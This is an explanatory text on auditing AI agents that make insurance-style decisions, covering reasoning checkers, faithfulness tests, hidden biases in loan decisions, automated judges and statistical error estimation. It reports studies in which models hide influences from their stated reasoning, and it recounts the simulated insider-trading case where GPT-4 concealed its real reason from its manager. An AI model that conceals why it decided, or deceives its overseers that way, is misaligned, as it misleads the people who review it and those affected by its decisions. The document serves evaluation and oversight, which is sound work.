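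A checker can fail by accepting bad reasoning or by rejecting good reasoning. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports 9.7% false acceptances and 11.4% false rejections in a small trial on ProcessBench, a 2025 set of mathematical solutions in which people had marked the first error. If the invented insurer ran a checker with the same rates on 10,000 traces, of which 1,000 contained bad reasoning, the checker would catch 903 of the bad traces but also flag 1,026 good ones. More than half of its alarms would be false. The insurer's staff could still use it to choose which traces to read, but not to reject decisions automatically.

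Longer and more open-ended solutions are harder to check. Solutions in Hard2Verify, another benchmark from 2025, average about nine steps, of which about four are wrong. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that Hard2Verify's developers tested 29 checkers. The best process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, reached only 0.35 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Newer models may well do better, but *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes finding the earliest error as difficult even for strong checkers.

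Checking only the arithmetic takes little effort but misses most bad reasoning. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), 67.1% of the wrong solutions contained no false equation, because the model had misread the question or chosen the wrong plan and then calculated correctly. For example, an agent might correctly divide a number of days by seven but count the days from the referral instead of the first session. The paper's arithmetic detector raised fewer alarms on solutions with a wrong plan than on correct solutions.

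Having an agent check its own work can make its answers worse. *Detection Is Not Enough* cites earlier experiments in which models became less accurate on school mathematics problems after revising their answers without outside feedback. The paper recommends judging a checker by how many wrong answers are fixed, and how many right ones are spoiled, when a model revises its answers after the checker raises an alarm.

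None of these error rates transfers directly to insurance. Looking up a date in a file is easier than following a proof, but deciding whether home exercises count as physiotherapy may be harder. The insurer can test its own checker by planting errors in sound traces, such as a changed date, an outdated rule or a missing exception, and counting how many the checker finds. The test should also include unaltered traces, because a checker that rejected everything would find every planted error.

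### Adding a factor and reading the explanation

The file and the policy give reviewers a rough standard for checking whether the stated reasoning is valid. They have no such standard for checking whether it is faithful, meaning that it is the real reason for the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that nobody can directly observe the true reasons to compare them with the stated ones, and that the measures in use capture different ideas of faithfulness. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They add or change one factor, check whether the decision changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions that factor.

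Suppose the invented insurer takes 1,000 requests that its agent approved and adds a line to each saying that another insurer denied it. Under the policy, that denial should not affect the decision. The agent now denies 100 of the requests, and its reasoning mentions the other insurer in 30 of those.

Faithfulness rate = decisions that moved and whose reasoning cites the factor / decisions that moved = 30 / 100 = 30%

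The insurer also needs a control, because agents sometimes change their decisions for no visible reason. If it reruns the 1,000 original files and 20 approvals become denials, about 20 of the 100 changes probably had nothing to do with the added line, so the agent had no influence to disclose in those cases. Excluding them would raise the rate to 30 in 80, or about 38%.

The test dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added cues, such as an answer suggested by an expert, to questions for language models. The cues shifted the models' answers, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention them. In 2025 Anthropic ran a larger version with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

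*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the source of these earlier results, repeated the exercise on 12 models with public weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer, and switched to that answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, and model size made little difference. They most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as an answer obtained by unauthorised access (79%), and least often acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before (36%). The last result matters to an insurer whose agent can see earlier decisions on a patient's file, because the agent may follow them without saying so.

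These rates depend heavily on how the explanations are graded. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of them as faithful, while a combination of keyword search and three other models classified 82.6% as faithful. For hints that quoted a professor, the rates were 54% and 97%, probably because naming the professor was enough to pass the keyword search, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's study used more explicit hints and broader grading, so the difference does not show that the model's explanations became more faithful.

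Young also compared the models' working notes with the answers they gave users. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the notes mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its notes and in none of its answers. A denial letter sent to a patient is equivalent to the answer, so the insurer should test the letter as well as the notes.

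### Influences that arrive in documents

Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message. An insurer's agent gets nearly all its information from tools that fetch records, and models disclose less when the hint comes from a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, along with signs of what the user would prefer to hear. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. An explanation passed only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer, since a model can mention a preference without disclosing that the preference influenced its answer.

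The researchers also calculated how often an influence goes unrecorded:

Unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision to do so, then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers, follow it without recording that decision. This share is useful alongside the faithfulness rate because a model that rarely acknowledges influences may also rarely give in to them. For all 15 models, the share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came through a tool. It was also usually higher when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary.

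Telling a model to name the source of each piece of information did not reliably improve disclosure. The instruction narrowed the disclosure gap between tools and messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because disclosure got worse for messages. An insurer that adds such an instruction should measure its effect before relying on it.

### Loan decisions with an unmentioned factor

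In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences already present in realistic decisions about loans, job interviews and university places, rather than planting artificial hints. A model read some of the applications and proposed factors that might matter. For each factor, the researchers produced two versions of every application that differed only in that factor, and counted how many decisions flipped in each direction. They reported a factor as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect and the reasoning mentioned it in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

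Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. Among pairs where the decision differed between the two versions of an application, its reasoning cited religion in 12.4%. In one pair, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was the same in both versions. The model rejected one version on the stated grounds that this ratio was an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed it. Either explanation could pass a claim-by-claim check, so a reviewer would have to read both to see the inconsistency.

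Three models also favoured loan applicants who wrote fluent English, by 2 to 5 points, without mentioning this in their stated reasoning. The invented insurer, whose agent wrongly denies more patients with translated records, would have good reason to run this test. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method found 85% of the biases, so a clean result is reassuring but not conclusive. Some altered applications may also have differed from the originals in more than the intended factor. The seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may not have the same biases.

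Tests of the latest models suggest a change in where the influences on their answers are revealed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes health questions on which an added factor shifted the model's answers while its reasoning gave a seemingly independent rationale. Astra's final answers cited the factor more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This reverses Young's pattern, in which the working notes revealed more than the answers. Across OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning was generally less informative than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter. An evaluator cannot assume that a new version of a model reveals as much as the old one, or that the information appears in the same place.

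### Changing the fact that the explanation cites

An explanation also implies a prediction. If a claim was denied because the patient had only five weeks of physiotherapy, a sixth week should turn the denial into an approval. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by how well they predict such changes. In one of their cases, a model misdescribed a line of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two of the code's labels, "max" and "min", cut this to 1 in 30, which showed that the names had misled the model. Investigations of this kind cost one or two dollars each, so an insurer could afford to run them on disputed denials.

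The same researchers tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped another model predict the effect of such edits, and none did. At least for these tools and models, reading internal activity is therefore not yet a substitute for rerunning the model.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether the reasons models give for rejections affect their choices. Small open models chose between short profiles and named something missing from one they had ruled out. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In three of the models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The result did not hold in three other models, or when the first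 three had more options to choose from. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the profile the model had criticised than in one it had not mentioned, so editing a file can itself affect a decision. An insurer that adds a missing physiotherapy record to see whether a denial reverses should therefore add an irrelevant record to another copy of the file as a control.

A reason can be true and faithful but still be of little use to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing failed because their assets exceeded $100,000. They also owned a suitable home, which bars admission on its own. A model gave only the assets as the reason for the denial. If the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, they would have been refused again.

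Arunkumar V encoded seven sets of rules, including those for American food assistance, housing and student aid, so that a program could work out exactly which changes would reverse each denial. Twenty models then explained denials under those rules. When a denial had several grounds, 37% of the explanations that stated one ground completely and correctly would still have left an applicant who followed them refused. Automated judges passed nearly all explanations when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge spotted the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

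The five leading commercial models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave workable explanations for 92% to 99% of denials with several grounds. Models did worse on denials with four or more separate grounds, where six of the nine sets of results from leading or reasoning models fell below 80%. Asking for every ground improved the results of all the open models that had room to improve. The insurer could also ask for every ground, then test the denial letter by making the changes it implies. Otherwise, a patient who appeals by answering the only stated ground may lose on one the letter left out.

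### An insider trade with a false explanation

In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, an AI agent gave a false account of its decision. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, played an investment manager at a simulated firm under pressure to perform, and received an inside tip about a company. Ren and colleagues recount that the agent acted on the tip in most runs and usually concealed the reason in its report to its manager. It had not been instructed to lie. The strongest instruction against illegal trading cut the rate of such trades almost to zero.

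An auditor who relied on the agent's report would have concluded that the trade was made on legitimate grounds. If the market facts in the report were true, checking them would have strengthened that conclusion, and a profit would have seemed to confirm it. The evidence against the trade was the message containing the tip, which reached the agent before it placed the order. An auditor who found that message could rerun the decision without it and see whether the agent still bought the shares.

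*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the experiment does not establish that GPT-4 formed a deceptive aim of its own. The model was continuing a role-play whose story already supplied the temptation, and changes to its instructions substantially altered how often it made the trade. This is a fair objection to the claim about intent, but the manager received a false report either way. Ren and colleagues accordingly rank an agent's own reasoning last among types of audit evidence, below logs, reruns and outside records. They treat it as a set of claims to test, much as an auditor treats statements by a company's management.

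### Whether reasons matter when decisions are right

Some people would ignore the reasoning altogether, because if an agent decides correctly on a large and representative set of cases, its written reasoning seems to matter little. There is evidence that the reasoning sometimes has no effect on the decision. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) suggests that many reasoning steps come after the model has settled on its answer. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), most of the models that gave opposite answers to the same question reached them through very similar reasoning. A persuasive explanation might also make a reviewer less likely to notice a wrong decision.

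This position is largely right for estimating how often an agent is wrong, but it holds only if the test cases represent future cases. The unsound stroke trace gets the right score for one patient but would fail for another whose creatinine was normal. Reading the trace reveals this flaw, while testing can reveal it only if the test set includes such a patient. In regulated work, the right answer is also often unknown or disputed, so evaluators have fewer scored outcomes than the argument assumes.

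An error rate also does not help a patient who has a right to specific reasons and needs them for an appeal. A letter stating that the agent is right 94% of the time would not include any reason the patient could contest.

Reasoning can be useful without being perfectly faithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. But this advantage varies. When Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna look for answers tailored to a user's preference, seeing the reasoning improved detection only slightly when the preference was in the user's message, and not measurably when it came through a tool. The written steps may influence the answer more when the task is hard. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which planted errors in models' reasoning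 to see whether the answers changed, concludes that the steps' influence depends on how hard the task is.

An insurer therefore learns much more from a trace that contains a fault than from one that doesn't, because an improper influence on the decision may not appear in the trace. If the agent writes that six sessions amount to six weeks, for example, the insurer has found an error worth looking for in other files.

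People also often construct their reasons after deciding. A human reviewer who dislikes a particular clinic may sincerely cite the missing week of physiotherapy as the reason for a refusal. Appeals still work because they usually test whether the stated grounds justify the decision, regardless of the reviewer's actual motive. It would be odd to hold an agent's letter to a higher standard in an ordinary appeal. Knowing whether the stated reason is the real one becomes essential when someone suspects that an improper factor, such as the applicant's religion, changed the outcome of decisions that each look sound on their own. An agent is easier to examine for this than a person, because the insurer can give it the same file a thousand times with one fact changed, while a human reviewer would soon recognise the file.

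## Estimating the error rate of live decisions from samples and automated judges

Once the agent is deciding real requests, the insurer has no correct answers to compare the agent's decisions with. Having experts decide all 10,000 requests a month again would cancel out the work the agent saves. The insurer can instead have experts check a sample, have an automated judge check every decision, or combine the two. In the examples below, the agent's true error rate is 6%, as in the first table, but the insurer does not know that.

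### How many decisions to check

Suppose experts check 400 requests drawn at random and find 24 wrong decisions, or 6%. Another draw might have turned up 17 or 32. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples, and for a random sample it is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of wrong decisions in the sample and n is the number checked. Here that gives 6% ± 2.3 points, or 3.7% to 8.3%. The formula is crude when errors are rare. Wilson's interval, a common replacement, runs from 4.1% to 8.8%.

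The width of the confidence interval depends on how many decisions the experts check, and hardly at all on what share of the total they check. A sample of 400 gives about the same width for a million decisions as for 10,000. Halving the width requires checking four times as many decisions.

If the experts find no errors, the formula gives 0% ± 0, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain to make no errors. A better upper bound is the error rate at which a sample with no errors would have only a 5% chance of occurring. An agent with error rate p gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A hundred decisions without an error therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 3%.

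An insurer needs 299 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1%, and it needs more cases if it finds any errors.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The insurer has to choose a row before it starts, because adding cases until some row is satisfied gives a bad agent several chances to pass. The first row is also hard for good agents to pass. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without a mistake. Giving that agent an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,950 cases, with up to 12 errors allowed.

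All these figures hold only if the cases are independent. If most of the sample comes from one clinic whose notes the agent reads well, 299 cases without an error provide only as much evidence as a far smaller independent sample.

Financial auditors have dealt with the same problem for decades, and they start by setting the largest error they would accept. When they test a control, such as a second signature on every payment, this limit is called the tolerable rate of deviation. If it is 5%, a sample of 59 payments with no missing signatures is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. When they test a sum of money, the limit is called the tolerable misstatement, which is the largest total error they would accept in the accounts.

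In monetary unit sampling, a common method for the second kind of test, each dollar has the same chance of selection, so large payments come up more often. Suppose the invented insurer's 8,800 approvals are worth $44 million and its auditor would tolerate $880,000 in wrong payments, which is 2%. By the rule of three, the auditor selects 3 / 0.02 = 150 dollars and checks the payment each belongs to. This protects the insurer's accounts but not its patients, because a denial pays nothing, so the auditor would never select one. The insurer needs a separate tolerable rate for wrong denials and, as with the cost weights, should set it before seeing any results.

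### Checking more of the risky decisions

The agent denies 12% of requests, so a random sample of 400 contains only about 48 denials. To learn more about denials, the insurer can check a larger share of them than of other decisions, then correct for this when estimating the overall error rate.

| | Decisions in the month | Checked | Found wrong | Each checked case stands for | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
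| Denials | 1,200 | 180 | 60 | 6.67 | 400 |
| Approvals | 8,800 | 220 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 65 | | 600 |

Of the 400 decisions checked, 65 (16%) were wrong. This overstates the agent's overall error rate because the insurer oversampled the riskiest decisions. Weighting each checked decision by the number of decisions it represents gives an estimate of 600 errors in 10,000, or 6%.

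Both estimates become more precise with no extra work for the experts. The margin of error for the overall rate falls slightly, from ± 2.3 points to ± 1.9. For the share of denials that are wrong, the margin is ± 7 points, compared with ± 13 for a sample of 48 denials. However, each sampled approval carries a lot of weight, so one more wrong approval in the sample would add 40 errors to the estimate.

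Other signs of risk, such as low stated confidence, an expensive treatment or a translated record, can be used in the same way. The method works only if every decision has some chance of being selected and the insurer knows what each decision's chance was. A file of complaints meets neither condition, so no weighting can turn it into an error rate.

### How automated judges grade

Experts are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a model to check decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used automated judges on medical tasks. The evaluator writes a prompt with the criteria and the scale. The judge scores a single answer, picks the better of two, compares claims with a reference, or attaches a label such as "unsafe". Some evaluators add graded examples to the prompt, let the judge look up guidelines, or have several models vote.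 The invented insurer's judge would read the file, the policy and the agent's decision, and flag the decision if it seemed wrong.

Judges have known biases. A judge comparing two answers may prefer whichever comes first. It may also reward length, or fluent writing that hides weak reasoning. Evaluators can reduce these effects by shuffling the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote each one and controlling for length.

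Judges' favouritism towards their own and related models is harder to remove. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too highly. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. In Afrasyab's missing-information study, four models judged one another's answers, and a model tended to score better with the judge from its own company. For GPT-5.5 the advantage was about 10 percentage points, enough to change which model looked safest. The statistical evidence for this is thin, because four judges can be matched to models in only 24 ways, so the reported p-value of 0.04 is about the lowest the test could have produced. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic sign of self-preference in three leading models on four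 medical tasks.

### When the judge makes the agent's mistakes

An impartial judge can still miss errors because it makes them too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13% respectively.

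Models from the same company shared more errors, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors overlapped, even when different companies had built them. An insurer that buys its judge from a different company than its agent therefore removes some of the overlap, but probably not most of it. The models in the study are old, but the trend it found gives no reason to expect newer models' errors to overlap less.

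When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, the grades were systematically biased. Models weaker than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes were marked correct. The grading also underrated stronger models, since their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

Errors shared by the judge and the agent are harder to catch in yes-or-no decisions, because there is only one wrong answer. If the judge decides each request for itself and compares its answer with the agent's, it will pass every decision that both get wrong. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of the requests that the agent gets right and on 20% of those that the agent gets wrong. It is then four times as likely to be wrong when the agent has made an error that the insurer needs it to catch.

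### How well judges agree with experts

In medicine, Li and colleagues found 13 studies that reported how often judges agreed with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported kappa, with a median of 0.78. Judges did best on narrow tasks with clear criteria and worst on open-ended ones such as counselling. Agreement also depended on the standard of comparison. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Another judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts but 0.24 after the researchers altered them, which suggests it may be unreliable at catching errors.

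For complex reasoning about diagnosis and safety, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.47 to 0.71 for LLM judges, not far below the 0.57 to 0.73 that physicians scored against each other.

Buckley and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians on five tasks. The best model for each task matched the physicians' agreement with one another on three tasks and fell 5 and 11 points short on the other two. Which models would do well on a given task could not be predicted. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, while the other two agreed 28% and 30% of the time. Claude was the harshest grader on one task and the most lenient on another.

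The same researchers trained a much smaller open model on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. This raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 points and brought it level with the physicians on three tasks. Putting scored examples in the prompt was less reliable, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. An insurer could train a judge the same way on its own experts' decisions, as long as it measured the judge on different cases.

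Results in law and finance are similar. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had models and professionals grade answers to 101 legal and financial tasks. The two best models agreed with the professionals at a kappa of about 0.60, and the professionals agreed with each other at 0.59. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a panel of three models graded 4,052 items from financial reports, and its majority verdict matched that of three analysts 90% of the time. *AppellateGen* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.45 between its judge and four legal experts on appeal judgments. The paper calls this agreement substantial, but it is lower than the invented reviewers' 0.5. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o, already an old model at the time, marked answers to a Polish legal exam. It gave higher marks than the official committee every time and missed most of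 the legal weaknesses the committee had listed.

Most of these studies graded written answers rather than decisions. A high agreement rate can also mislead. A judge that passed every decision unread would agree with experts 94% of the time, almost as often as the judge described above, which is wrong on 5% of right decisions and 20% of wrong ones and agrees 94.1% of the time. The insurer therefore needs to know separately how often its judge catches wrong decisions and how often it passes right ones.

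### Rules that label behaviour

Replacing the judge with a program removes the variation in grading, but the program may measure the wrong thing. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, October 2026) audited several behaviour detectors, which are rules that read a trace and attach labels such as "verified". The agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a false result 15% of the time. The researchers had planted these faults, so they knew what the calculator should have returned, what it did return and which value the agent then used.

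One detector recorded a check whenever an agent repeated an earlier calculation. It matched a human reviewer's reading on 67 of 81 traces (83%), but kappa was only 0.29 because 75 of the traces contained no real check. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the detector had counted mere repetition as a check, such as when an agent was looping. Two people who had not seen the labels then read another set of traces and agreed with each other no better, with a kappa of 0.29. This is partly because people apply the word "verified" differently to the same trace.

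The detector also missed real corrections. Agents often replaced the calculator's false value with the correct one without calling the tool again or mentioning the error. Depending on the model, this happened in 10% to 85% of the faults that could be classified. In these cases the answer was correct but the detector recorded no check, so an overseer who read only the labels would not learn that the tool was broken.

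In a second task, the agents had to look up molecular energies, which they could not work out themselves, and they used a false value in 681 of 702 cases. Several models that had re-run the calculator on simple arithmetic never did so in this task. An insurer that tests whether its agent questions bad data should therefore use facts the agent cannot guess, such as the date of a patient's last session.

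Technical failures also distorted the scores. The model gpt-oss-20b appeared to get 52% of the chemistry questions right when no faults had been planted, but it got 97% on the runs that the server had handled properly. Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each label with the evidence for it and a record of whether the question applied to that trace and whether something cut the run short.

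In their figures, the detector for correct answers matched the reviewer on all 67 traces compared, but the exact 95% interval still allows for disagreement on up to 5.4% of traces.

### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the insurer's judge flags 80% of wrong decisions (a sensitivity of 0.80) and passes 95% of right ones (a specificity of 0.95).

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
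| Wrong decisions | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Right decisions | 470 | 8,930 | 9,400 |
| Total | 950 | 9,050 | 10,000 |

Of 10,000 decisions, the judge flags 9.5%, although only 6% are wrong. It misses 120 of the 600 errors, but its 5% false-alarm rate means it also flags 470 of the 9,400 correct decisions. The two kinds of mistake would cancel out only if the agent's error rate were 20%, so the raw count of flags is too high below that rate and too low above it.

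The raw count also understates improvement. If the insurer halved the agent's error rate to 3%, the flagged share would fall only from 9.5% to 7.3%, because most of the remaining flags would be false alarms.

The flagged share depends on the true error rate in a known way:

flagged = error × sensitivity + (1 − error) × (1 − specificity)

Rogan and Gladen, who worked on disease screening, solved this for the error rate in 1978:

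error = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.045 / 0.75 = 0.06

The numerator subtracts the 5% of decisions that the judge would flag even if the agent never erred. The denominator, called Youden's J, is the rate at which the judge flags wrong decisions minus the rate at which it flags right ones. Dividing by it corrects for the errors the judge misses.

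To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the insurer has experts label 400 randomly drawn decisions, and the judge grades the same 400.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find the decision wrong | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Experts find it right | 19 | 357 | 376 |
| Total | 38 | 362 | 400 |

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses these labels without calculating sensitivity or specificity at all. It takes the judge's rate on the unlabelled decisions and subtracts the judge's average mistake on the labelled ones:

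error = flagged share of the other 9,600 − (flagged share of the 400 − share of the 400 that experts find wrong) = 9.5% − (9.5% − 6.0%) = 6.0%

The experts found 24 errors in 400 decisions, so the insurer already had its 6% estimate, and the judge can improve only its precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the uncertainty of each method. With the invented judge, the plain version has a slightly wider interval than the expert labels alone. The judge disagrees with the experts about as often as the agent errs, so correcting for its mistakes adds as much noise as its extra 9,600 verdicts remove.

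A tuned version called PPI++ gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

error = share of the 400 that experts find wrong + λ × (flagged share of the other 9,600 − flagged share of the 400)

With λ at 1 this is the plain method, and with λ at 0 the judge has no effect on the estimate. The best value here is about 0.47. Suppose the 400 sampled decisions contained only 18 errors and the judge flagged 33 of them. The judge flags 9.5% of the other decisions but only 8.3% of the sample, which suggests that the sample is unusually easy, so the formula raises the estimate from 4.5% to 5.1%. Over many samples, such adjustments make the estimate as precise as about 620 expert labels would, so the insurer gets the equivalent of 220 extra labels for the cost of running the judge.

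| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Estimate next month, if the true rate is 9% and the insurer reuses the old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 6.0% | ± 2.3 points | 6.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 6.0% | ± 3.1 points | 9.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.0% | ± 2.4 points | 8.3% |
| PPI++ | 6.0% | ± 1.9 points | 7.1% |

Rogan-Gladen has the widest margin, but the last column shows a reason to use it. The other methods assume that the labelled decisions are a random sample of the ones being estimated, which is no longer true if the agent gets worse after the experts have finished labelling. Rogan-Gladen assumes only that the judge's error rates on wrong decisions and on right ones have not changed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for that reason, while Chen and colleagues favour PPI++ for its precision.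 An insurer that can get fresh random labels every month should use PPI++, and one that must rely on an old set is safer with Rogan-Gladen.

A judge must be very accurate before Rogan-Gladen gives a more precise estimate than the experts' labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if 6% of decisions are wrong, the judge would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 95% each, even with unlimited decisions to grade. They tested seven judges against people's votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than the weaker judges. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

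### When the correction fails

Because most decisions are right, the Rogan-Gladen estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the judge flags 9.5% of decisions, changing the specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 gives an estimated error rate of 3.4%, while changing it to 0.97 gives 8.4%. Estimating specificity to within two percentage points takes several hundred expert labels.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge usually flags 5% of correct decisions by mistake but now flags only 4% of all decisions, the estimated error rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study that applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, set such results to zero. An insurer that got a negative estimate would have reason to measure the judge's accuracy again.

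The weaker the judge, the closer J is to zero. Rogan-Gladen divides by J, so when J is near zero, small errors in its inputs become large errors in the estimate. PPI++ is less affected because λ shrinks along with J, and the estimate relies increasingly on the experts' labels.

It is dangerous to measure the judge's error rates on one agent and use them for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of sensitivity and specificity figures for both models, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The raw verdicts also put Gemma behind, but the correction made the error more than twice as large. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers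 and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

Fiedler suggests publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when these figures are poor. Even acceptable figures don't guarantee a correct comparison, however. On mathematics questions, the judges' figures looked acceptable and the two models were practically tied, but the shared correction still gave one of them a confident lead.

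Having experts label only the decisions that the judge flags is another mistake. They would find 480 errors among the 950 flagged decisions but never see the 120 errors that the judge passed. The insurer would then put its error rate at 4.8%, which is too low, and could not measure the judge's sensitivity. Experts therefore also need to label some of the decisions that the judge passed. The insurer can still check flagged decisions more often if it weights them as in the earlier table. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results do not influence which cases come next, so changing the selection in response to what the experts find takes more care.

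All these methods estimate the error rate that experts would have found by reviewing every decision, so any mistakes the experts share carry over into the estimate. Correcting the rate also does not show whether the judge was right in a particular case, and nearly half of the judge's flags are false. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends that when several judges disagree on a case, financial firms send it to an expert instead of averaging the scores.

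### Noticing when the error rate changes

An error rate measured in March may be wrong by June, because patients, policies and clinics' paperwork change. The simplest way to detect a change in the error rate is a control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s. The insurer plots the share of decisions that the judge flags each week and draws limits three standard errors above and below the usual share. With 2,500 requests a week and a usual share of 9.5%, the limits are 7.7% and 11.3%. If the agent's error rate rose from 6% to 9%, the flagged share would rise to about 11.8%, and the chart would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the rise in any given week.

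A rise from 6% to 7% is much harder to detect. The chance of an alarm would be about 5% a week, so the insurer might wait months for one. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up each week's excess over the expected value, detects small lasting changes sooner.

Many software teams test for a change every time a new result comes in, using a threshold meant for a single test. This is risky because a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has another chance to raise one each time it runs. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran such a rolling test on streams of judge scores in which nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of them.

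Sequential tests allow constant checking. One kind works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The insurer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.237 whenever the judge flags a decision and by 0.975 whenever it passes one. Each multiplier is the probability of that verdict if the flagged share is 11.75%, divided by its probability at the usual 9.5%. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, since 0.095 × 1.237 + 0.905 × 0.975 = 1, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the alarm level of 20, however often the insurer checks. If the agent's error rate has risen to 9%, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 1,100 requests, or little more than three days. If the error rate stays normal for a long time before rising, the stake shrinks in the meantime, which delays the alarm.

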